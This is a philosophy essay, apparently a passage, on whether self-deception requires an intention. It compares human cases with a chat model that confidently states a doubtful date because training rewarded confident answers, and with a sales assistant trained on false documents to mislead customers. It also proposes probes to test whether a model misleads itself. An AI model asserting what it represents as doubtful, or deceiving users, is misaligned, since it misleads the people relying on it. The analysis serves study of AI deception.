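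In a sadder example from Scott-Kakures, Sammy is a mathematician with no friends or lovers and a family history of early Alzheimer's disease. He is happy with mathematics but knows that he won't be able to enjoy it for ever. So he fills notebooks with invented friendships, love affairs and travels, pays strangers to send him matching letters and photographs, and arranges for a trustee to deliver everything to him when the time comes. Years later he opens the boxes and is delighted, because he believes that he really knew all these people.

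Neither the official nor Sammy has a deceptive intention at the moment of being fooled. Scott-Kakures agrees that this alone is no objection. A golfer's part in sinking a putt ends when she strikes the ball, and a deceiver can die before his victim believes the lie and still have deceived him. So if the chat model has no intention when it answers "1847", that alone does not rule out self-deception, because the intention might have come earlier, during training.

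The analogy has some appeal because, in both cases, something left over from the earlier phase leads to the false statement. The model also has no record of the comparisons that shaped its weights, so it may have as little information about the origin of its confidence as the official has about the origin of her diary.

But the official had a plan, even though she later forgot it. When she wrote the diary, she represented the goal of one day believing herself innocent. If the reason for the model's confidence is free-floating, nothing represented a comparable goal during training. Suppose the official had made no plan, but a fire destroyed the records, a clerk's mistake placed her in another city on the day of the crime, and she forgot the rest. She would have the same false belief without having deceived herself. The model's confidence is less of a coincidence than this, because training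 favoured it, but training can favour a result that nothing planned.

The official who reads the diary is the person who faked it. The same network also exists before and after training, but that is not enough to make the cases alike. If an assistant had faked the diary while the official slept, the official would still have existed throughout, but the assistant would have deceived her. A chat model is closer in this respect to the sleeping official than to the forger, because although it produces the answers that people compare, a separate procedure calculates and makes the changes to its weights.

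A model could in principle take a more active part in its own deception. Suppose that during training it worked out that its answers would affect its later weights, and chose them so that it would later believe something false. It would then be like a person who fakes a diary to mislead their later self. However, the model would represent that goal, so its reason would not be free-floating.

Some people would relax the requirement that the deceiver and the deceived be the same, and treat the earlier and later Sammy as if they were two agents. Scott-Kakures objects that this turns Sammy's self-deception into the deception of one agent by another, and compares Sammy with Othello. Iago intends to deceive Othello, while Othello is honestly trying to find out whether Desdemona is faithful. Othello causes himself to have a false belief by attending to the evidence that Iago supplies, but he does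 so unintentionally. This isn't puzzling, because Iago and Othello are two people pursuing two projects, but there is only one Sammy.

Scott-Kakures concludes that Sammy intentionally sets up conditions in which he will deceive himself unintentionally. Mele illustrates the distinction with an example in which someone offers Ann $10,000 if she offends Bob unintentionally. She knows that she is curt on the telephone when she is busy, so she takes on an absorbing project and hopes that he will call. When he does, she offends him out of thoughtlessness. Her plan explains why she is busy, but she is not acting on it when she speaks to him.

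Davidson discusses a similar case, in which someone who dreads a meeting a year away could write the wrong date in his appointment book and count on his bad memory. Davidson does not regard this as a pure case of self-deception, because the intention that produced the false belief does not sustain it, and the belief need not be irrational. Sammy's belief is reasonable too, given what is in the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that self-deception often seems to happen instantly, as when a philosopher reads an accurate letter of rejection and still thinks her article is excellent.

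The appeal to an earlier phase therefore fails whether the official's earlier and later selves count as two agents or one. If they are two, she resembles a trained model more closely, but her case is no longer *self*-deception. If they are one, she may have deceived herself, but her case differs from the model's because the procedure that trained the model is separate from it.

### Who is deceived?

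Adding an intention to the training would not solve this problem. A manufacturer might train a sales assistant on false documents so that it sincerely tells customers that a television has a feature it lacks. Davidson discusses a similar case, the claim that Ronald Reagan lied to himself about selling arms to Iran in exchange for hostages. If Reagan persuaded himself of a falsehood to mislead investigators, Davidson says, he was in effect lying to a messenger, his future self, who would then repeat the lie in good faith. The manufacturer also lies to a messenger, but its messenger is a different agent. The case therefore involves an intention to deceive, and perhaps a deceived model, but no self-deception.

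One could treat the whole company as the self. If its managers later relied on the assistant and came to believe what it said about the television, we might say that the company had deceived itself. Philosophers disagree about whether groups can deceive themselves. Even if they can, the managers would have represented the intention, and the self-deceiver would be the company.

It is also doubtful that a model like the one in the composer case is deceived at all. As the case is described, there is no indication that the model's internal state stops marking the date as probably false, so the user is the one who ends up with a false belief. An intention to mislead a reader would make the model more like a liar, but it would not satisfy the intent clause, which requires an intention to deceive oneself.

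Some philosophers no longer require the self-deceiver to hold the false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals that replace it with pretence, hope, imagination or a state between believing and not believing. A model that asserts what it marks as false would fit some of these descriptions better. But every liar asserts what he thinks is false, so to distinguish the model from a liar, we would still have to find some way in which the model itself was deceived.

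A chat model keeps something like a diary, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. Suppose it states that the composer died in 1847, and the user then asks how old she was when she died. The model subtracts her year of birth from 1847 and gives the result. Its internal state may still mark the date as doubtful, or reading its own earlier sentence may have changed that state so that it no longer does. The experiment in which a prompt led Gemini to think it was Qwen suggests that text can have such an effect. Researchers could test this by applying the same probe before and after the model states the date.

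If the probe showed a change, the model would have misled itself in a fairly literal sense, with no trainer intervening between the two moments. This would be a better parallel to the official's diary than training is, but it would still lack her plan. If the model wrote "1847" only because confident answers had earned approval, its later belief would be an unintended result of having to read its own words.

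### Stating the reason afterwards

People often find reasons for their actions only after acting. The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that such rationalization creates new mental states rather than uncovering hidden ones, and he calls it "not a discovery, but a fiction". He thinks the fiction is useful because the instincts and habits behind an action may have had good reasons that the person never represented.

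Veit and colleagues broadly agree, but they think rationalization also recovers something, because it reverse engineers free-floating rationales. One of their examples is the instinctive avoidance of heights. Someone might step back from a cliff without thinking and say afterwards that she did it because she could have fallen. No such thought moved her, so her statement is false as an account of the mechanism, but it correctly identifies why it makes sense for people to behave this way. Once she has put the reason into words, she can use it, for example by choosing a path with a railing next time.

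A person can therefore come to represent a rationale, and from then on it may guide her. But as Veit and colleagues note, a mental state that arises after an action cannot have caused it. If Allison one day admits that she put the letters away because she couldn't bear to read them, she may be reporting an intention she had all along, or she may be making sense of a habit. Her words alone don't settle which, and what she did when the drawer was full would be better evidence.

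The stated reason may also be wrong. In a reply to Cushman, Sarnecka argues that rationalization sometimes improves our decisions by making our beliefs *less* accurate, and that its main benefit is to make us more predictable and therefore more attractive as partners in cooperation. A chat model's explanations deserve at least as much caution. If someone asked the model why it sounded so sure about the composer, it might reply that people prefer confident answers. That could be true, but the model could have learned to say it from articles about how companies train chat models, without any access to its own history.

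If the model then went on sounding confident *because* people prefer it, the explanation would have become a goal, though the goal would be to please the user. Allison could go further and resolve to keep putting the letters away so that she can go on believing her daughter is doing well. This resolution would be hers, would guide what she did, and would have the content that intentionalists require. But she would also know why the letters were in the drawer, which brings back the dynamic paradox that a free-floating rationale had seemed to avoid.

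## Whether a purpose without an intention can do the same work

A reason that nobody represents can't be Allison's intention, but an intentionalist could change the clause. Where it now says that the self-deceiver intends to bring about the belief, it would say that something she does has that purpose. Nobody would need to represent a goal, so the dynamic paradox wouldn't arise.

### Purposes in place of intentions

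Some philosophers treat self-deception as purposive but not intended. Mark Johnston thought that anxiety can automatically turn a mind towards a comforting belief, much as a plant turns towards the light without intending to. He called this a mental tropism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. L. Smith based his model of self-deception on the mechanisms by which other organisms deceive.

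Biologists commonly say that a deceptive signal must benefit the sender and harm the receiver. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reject both conditions, partly because people tell white lies that help the listener and leave the speaker worse off. On their definition, a state is deceptive if it misinforms someone or keeps information from them, and doing so is its function. Like Millikan, they think that a thing's function depends on its history, and this separates deception from error. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near misinforms the others but doesn't deceive them. Such calls exist because they were accurate many times in the past.

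Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, extends this approach to people. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them look more beautiful. Pupils also widen when people look at someone who attracts them, and Krstić argues that the women looked more attractive because others unconsciously took their wide pupils as a sign of interest. The women couldn't have intended to create this false impression, since they didn't know about it. On his account, a person deceives herself if:

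1. She acts in a certain way because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that may be unconscious.
2. The function of acting this way in that context is to mislead.
3. As a result, she ends up misled about the matter.

Blaming the teacher makes Allison feel calmer, and she may notice this without noticing that it works by misleading her. But on this account she has deceived herself only if the function of blaming the teacher is to mislead. Krstić takes a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. That Allison feels better afterwards isn't enough to show that blaming was selected for misleading.

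### When a false belief is useful in itself

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett ask whether selection has ever favoured false beliefs because of their effects. They set strict requirements and rule out one candidate after another.

The belief must not come from a malfunction. Some patients with brain damage take their own reflection for a stranger because the system that forms their beliefs has broken down. But a straight stick looks bent in water even to people whose eyes work normally. To tell such cases apart, McKay and Dennett follow Millikan in appealing to history. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working normally, because it is doing what immune systems did for our ancestors, who never had transplants.

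The benefit must also be systematic. In an example from Stephen Stich, Harry knows when his flight leaves, catches it and dies when it crashes. A false belief about the time would have saved him, but one crash can't lead selection to favour mistakes about timetables.

The state must also be a belief and not just a cautious policy. People look both ways before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it's empty. They look because looking takes little effort and a mistake could kill them, not because they believe a car is coming. An animal that avoids doubtful food may likewise have no belief about whether the food is poisonous.

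Finally, the false belief must be useful in itself. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off for no reason is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves aren't useful, since we would prefer a detector that caught every fire without them. Similarly, a mind biased towards optimism may do better than an unbiased one even though its individual mistakes are only by-products.

McKay and Dennett also consider Robert Trivers's theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. They knew of no direct evidence for it. In one preliminary study, strangers met briefly, played an anonymous game in which they could cooperate or cheat, and then each chose one partner with whom to double the stakes. People who scored high on a measure of self-deception were chosen less often, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

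Only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or one's family, meet all the requirements. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. Such beliefs might help to keep couples together and parents devoted. Others may improve health directly. Among men diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s, those who most realistically accepted their coming death typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least, even after adjusting for age, symptoms and several other factors. But the men weren't assigned their attitudes at random, and living longer with an illness doesn't necessarily mean leaving more descendants.

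Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, a commentary on the paper, doubt some of the evidence. A small number of drivers cause most accidents, so most drivers may be right to think they are better than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one, and nine of the ten do better than that. Cokely and Feltz also think the requirements are too easy to meet, because a belief counts as a misbelief if it is wrong in any detail, and almost any benefit to the believer seems to be enough. They suspect useful false beliefs are much more common than the paper implies. In their response to the commentaries, McKay and Dennett conceded that religious beliefs might turn out to be another important kind.

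Allison resembles the admiring parents, so her tendency is a good candidate for having a purpose of this kind. But McKay and Dennett add that even a useful misbelief isn't useful *because* it is false. A high opinion of one's child does the same good if the child deserves it. If that's right, the purpose of Allison's tendency is to make her think well of her daughter, not to mislead her. This purpose resembles the modest intention that Bermúdez requires, which is to acquire a certain belief whether or not it is false. It fits Krstić's account less well, because he requires a function of misleading.

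### The composer again

Whether the chat model's confident "1847" is a malfunction depends on the standard. McKay and Dennett judge artefacts by what the designer intended and organisms by their history. A trained network is an artefact with a history of selection, so either standard could apply. By the designer's intention, the answer is probably a malfunction, because developers don't usually want a model to state doubtful dates as facts. By history, the model is working normally, because it is doing what earned approval in training. The revised clause relies on history, so the historical standard is the relevant one here.

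The benefit in training was also systematic. Unlike one lucky rating for a wrong date, the preference for confidence applied to a great many answers.

The requirement of a real belief is harder to meet. McKay and Dennett define a belief as a functional state that embodies an organism's endorsement of something as actual, and the model's internal state doesn't embody an endorsement of the date. Its answer looks more like the result of a policy of giving a date when in doubt. That policy is reckless, unlike the cautious policy of looking both ways before crossing a street, but both depend on the consequences of mistakes.

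It is also doubtful that a false belief in the model was useful in itself, because the raters rewarded the assertion and never saw what the model represented as true. The user may end up with a false belief, but McKay and Dennett set aside false beliefs that benefit someone other than the believer, such as those that liars cause.

Different training might produce a better candidate. Suppose raters scored whole conversations and marked models down for wavering about their earlier answers. A model might waver less if its internal state came to represent 1847 as true once it gave that answer. The changed state itself would then have helped earn the reward. Researchers could look for this by comparing copies of a model trained with and without the penalty for wavering.

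### Telling self-deception from a mistake

Intentionalists required an intention partly to distinguish self-deception from ordinary error, and a purpose seems able to do that too. Someone who sincerely says that Sydney is the capital of Australia misleads her listener by mistake, and Krstić complains that deflationary accounts can't distinguish self-deception from this kind of mistake. In Mele's example, Sid loves Roz, and when she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Krstić says that Sid, as Mele describes him, has only made a mistake, because he thinks he has found the truth. But Sid's false belief is more than a mistake if the function of his reasoning is to mislead him.

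Mele can answer that it was already more than that. Sid would have understood Roz if he hadn't wanted her to love him, but no wish explains the error about Sydney. Mele has also added a helpful condition, that the self-deceiver's belief comes from reasoning that she takes to be careful and wrongly thinks is properly directed.

If a purpose without a motive were enough for self-deception, too many things would count as self-deception. People tend to hear an approaching sound as arriving sooner than it will, and McKay and Dennett mention the suggestion that selection favoured this bias because reacting early is safer. A pedestrian who hears a bicycle and jumps out of its way too soon may therefore have made a mistake that has a purpose. She hasn't deceived herself, because no wish of hers led her to misjudge the bicycle. Krstić can exclude her case only because he requires a desire, emotion,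 interest or strategy.

The revised clause also makes Allison's case depend oddly on biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Neil Van Leeuwen's view that the capacity for self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. If biologists showed that he was right, someone who relied on an evolved purpose would have to say that Allison had never deceived herself, although nothing about her or the letters had changed. Krstić can avoid this because he says in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) that self-deception need not be adaptive. A habit might instead get its function from learning. Perhaps Allison has found over the years that blaming the messenger calms her. But then her own wish to be calm is part of the history, and a deflationist could have cited that wish from the start.

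### Why one belief and not another

Last year the school wrote that Allison's daughter might need glasses. Allison didn't want that to be true either, but she made an appointment the same day. People strongly want many things to be true, but only some of these wishes bias their beliefs. Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and he thinks an intention is the most straightforward explanation. On his account, Allison intended to believe that her daughter could read well, but had no such intention about her daughter's eyesight.

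A history of selection can't replace the intention here. If selection favoured parents who stayed calm about their children, that could explain why Allison tends to explain away bad news about her daughter. But it can't explain why she responded differently to the letter about the glasses, because her evolutionary history was the same when she read it.

Evolutionary history explains more if selection built a trigger into the tendency. McKay and Dennett describe the shear pin in a boat's engine, which is designed to break when the propeller hits a log so that more expensive parts survive. They suggest that whatever normally stops our wishes from shaping our beliefs might be built to give way under extreme stress. A possible example is a musician who lost the use of his limbs in a car crash and came to believe that his former partner, who had cut off all contact, was still faithful to him.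 But he also had severe head injuries, so his belief may have come from ordinary damage. If the mind has such a mechanism, selection explains why it exists, and stress explains why it gave way on a particular day. That stress is a present state of the person, much like the motives that deflationists already cite.

The same division applies to a network. Training explains why it has its weights, but explaining why it gave a particular answer also requires the question and the activations that question produced. Taylor and Bergen used a functional definition of deception in their games, partly because it is unclear whether language models have intentions. They count a message as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model and would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting reader acted on it. This definition can distinguish one occasion from another because it depends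 on what a falsehood could achieve in the current game, not on why training left the model with the habit.

Mele answers Bermúdez by appealing to the consequences of being wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a brand of chocolate and doesn't want to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Giving it up needlessly would upset him much more than unknowingly eating chocolate made by exploited farmers, so he needs more evidence to believe that the farmers are exploited than that they aren't. If he worked for a fair-trade organization, wrongly believing that they aren't could ruin his credibility, so he would look harder at the evidence.

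We can put rough numbers on this. Let a be the cost to Josh of wrongly believing that the chocolate is fine, b the cost of wrongly believing that it is tainted, and q the probability that it is fine. Believing that it is fine has an expected cost of (1 − q)a, and believing that it is tainted has an expected cost of qb. The first is lower when

q > a / (a + b)

If a is 1 and b is 9, Josh needs only a probability above 0.1 to conclude that the chocolate is fine. If his new job raises a to 9, he needs a probability above 0.5. Josh doesn't have to calculate these thresholds, as long as a and b affect how much evidence satisfies him.

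Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, doubts that error costs explain most self-deception. An engineer who demands overwhelming evidence that an aircraft is safe is being careful, and he isn't deceiving himself even if he wrongly concludes that it isn't ready to fly. The distress that Mele emphasizes isn't an error cost either, because Allison would suffer it whether the bad news was true or false. And mistakes in either direction often have serious consequences. If Allison wrongly believes that her daughter is fine, the girl may go without help for years, so it is far from obvious that Allison would see this as the less serious mistake.

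Bermúdez adds that people sometimes don't deceive themselves even when they would lose less by deceiving themselves. Mele replies that so many things affect what people believe that nobody should expect a complete explanation of every case. Intentionalists also still need to explain why Allison formed an intention about reading and not about glasses. So an intention helps less to explain selectivity than Bermúdez suggests, but Allison can at least have an intention on one occasion and lack it on another.

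### Looking for flaws

Lynch proposes a position between intentionalism and the view that a wish simply sets off a biased mechanism. He argues that self-deceivers act with the intention of finding something wrong with the unwelcome evidence, but without intending to deceive themselves or to acquire a belief.

Lynch relies on experiments such as one by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken, who gave women an article saying that caffeine greatly increases the risk of a serious breast disease. The article described three studies that supported the link and one that didn't, and the experimenters had put flaws in all four. Some of the women drank two to seven cups of coffee a day and others drank none. The coffee drinkers paid equal attention to both kinds of study, but they found more flaws than the other women did in the studies that supported the link and fewer in the one that didn't. Lynch points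 out that people who search for something normally intend to find it. The coffee drinkers seem to have searched for flaws in the bad news and checked the good news less carefully.

Neither part of this looks suspicious to the person doing it. Allison can know that she is looking for problems with a reading test, since reading tests do have problems. Her failure to examine her own excuses needn't be intentional, so she has no deceitful plan to conceal.

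This also suggests why the letter about the glasses had a different effect. Allison may have looked for a flaw in that one too, but an optician could settle the matter in half an hour. Two years of reading scores are much easier to blame on bad days and impatient teachers. Selection might explain why people search in this lopsided way, but explaining the result of each search requires knowing what Allison wanted and what she could find.

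### Who is responsible

Intentionalists can say that Allison is responsible for her false belief because she meant to acquire it. An evolved purpose is not a reason to hold her responsible, because she had no control over the natural selection that produced it. Similarly, we don't blame a plover for misleading a fox, even though its behavior evolved for that purpose.

Deflationists who hold self-deceivers responsible appeal to what self-deceivers can do now. Mele thinks that people can notice and resist many biases, especially when the subject is important to them. Annette Barnes criticizes some self-deceivers for lacking courage when courage wouldn't have required especially great effort or sacrifice. Neil Levy replies that self-deceivers rarely know that a bias is affecting them, so they usually lack the control that responsibility requires. Lynch can point to Allison's one-sided search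 and her failure to check her excuses, since people can be responsible for both actions and omissions. None of these arguments depends on the purpose of the tendency to self-deception. If Allison could have read the letter more carefully, she could have done so even if her tendency were a by-product.

If developers reward confidence even though they know raters can't check the answers, they may be responsible for the false dates that result, but this wouldn't make the model a self-deceiver.

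### What kind of account is left

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that intentionalists take self-deception to be intentional "or, at least, robustly purposive". These purposes are goals that the self-deceiver pursues, perhaps unconsciously, adjusting what she does as the evidence changes. A purpose that comes only from her ancestry isn't a goal of hers in this sense, so the definition doesn't seem to leave room for the revised clause. Krstić says his own account could pass as a refinement of either the traditional or the deflationary view, though he prefers to call it new.

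The revised clause is not intentionalist, because it no longer requires a state that represents the goal and guides the person towards it. If it still requires a desire or an emotion, as Krstić usually does, it is best understood as a deflationary account with an extra condition about history. Allison may well satisfy it, but most of the explanation comes from her wish. If the clause requires only a purpose, it is a deflationary account that requires no motive, and the pedestrian who jumped too early counts as a self-deceiver. The chat model fits only this second version, because training may have given its confidence a purpose, but nothing in the case suggests that the model wants the composer to have died in 1847 or wants to believe that she did.
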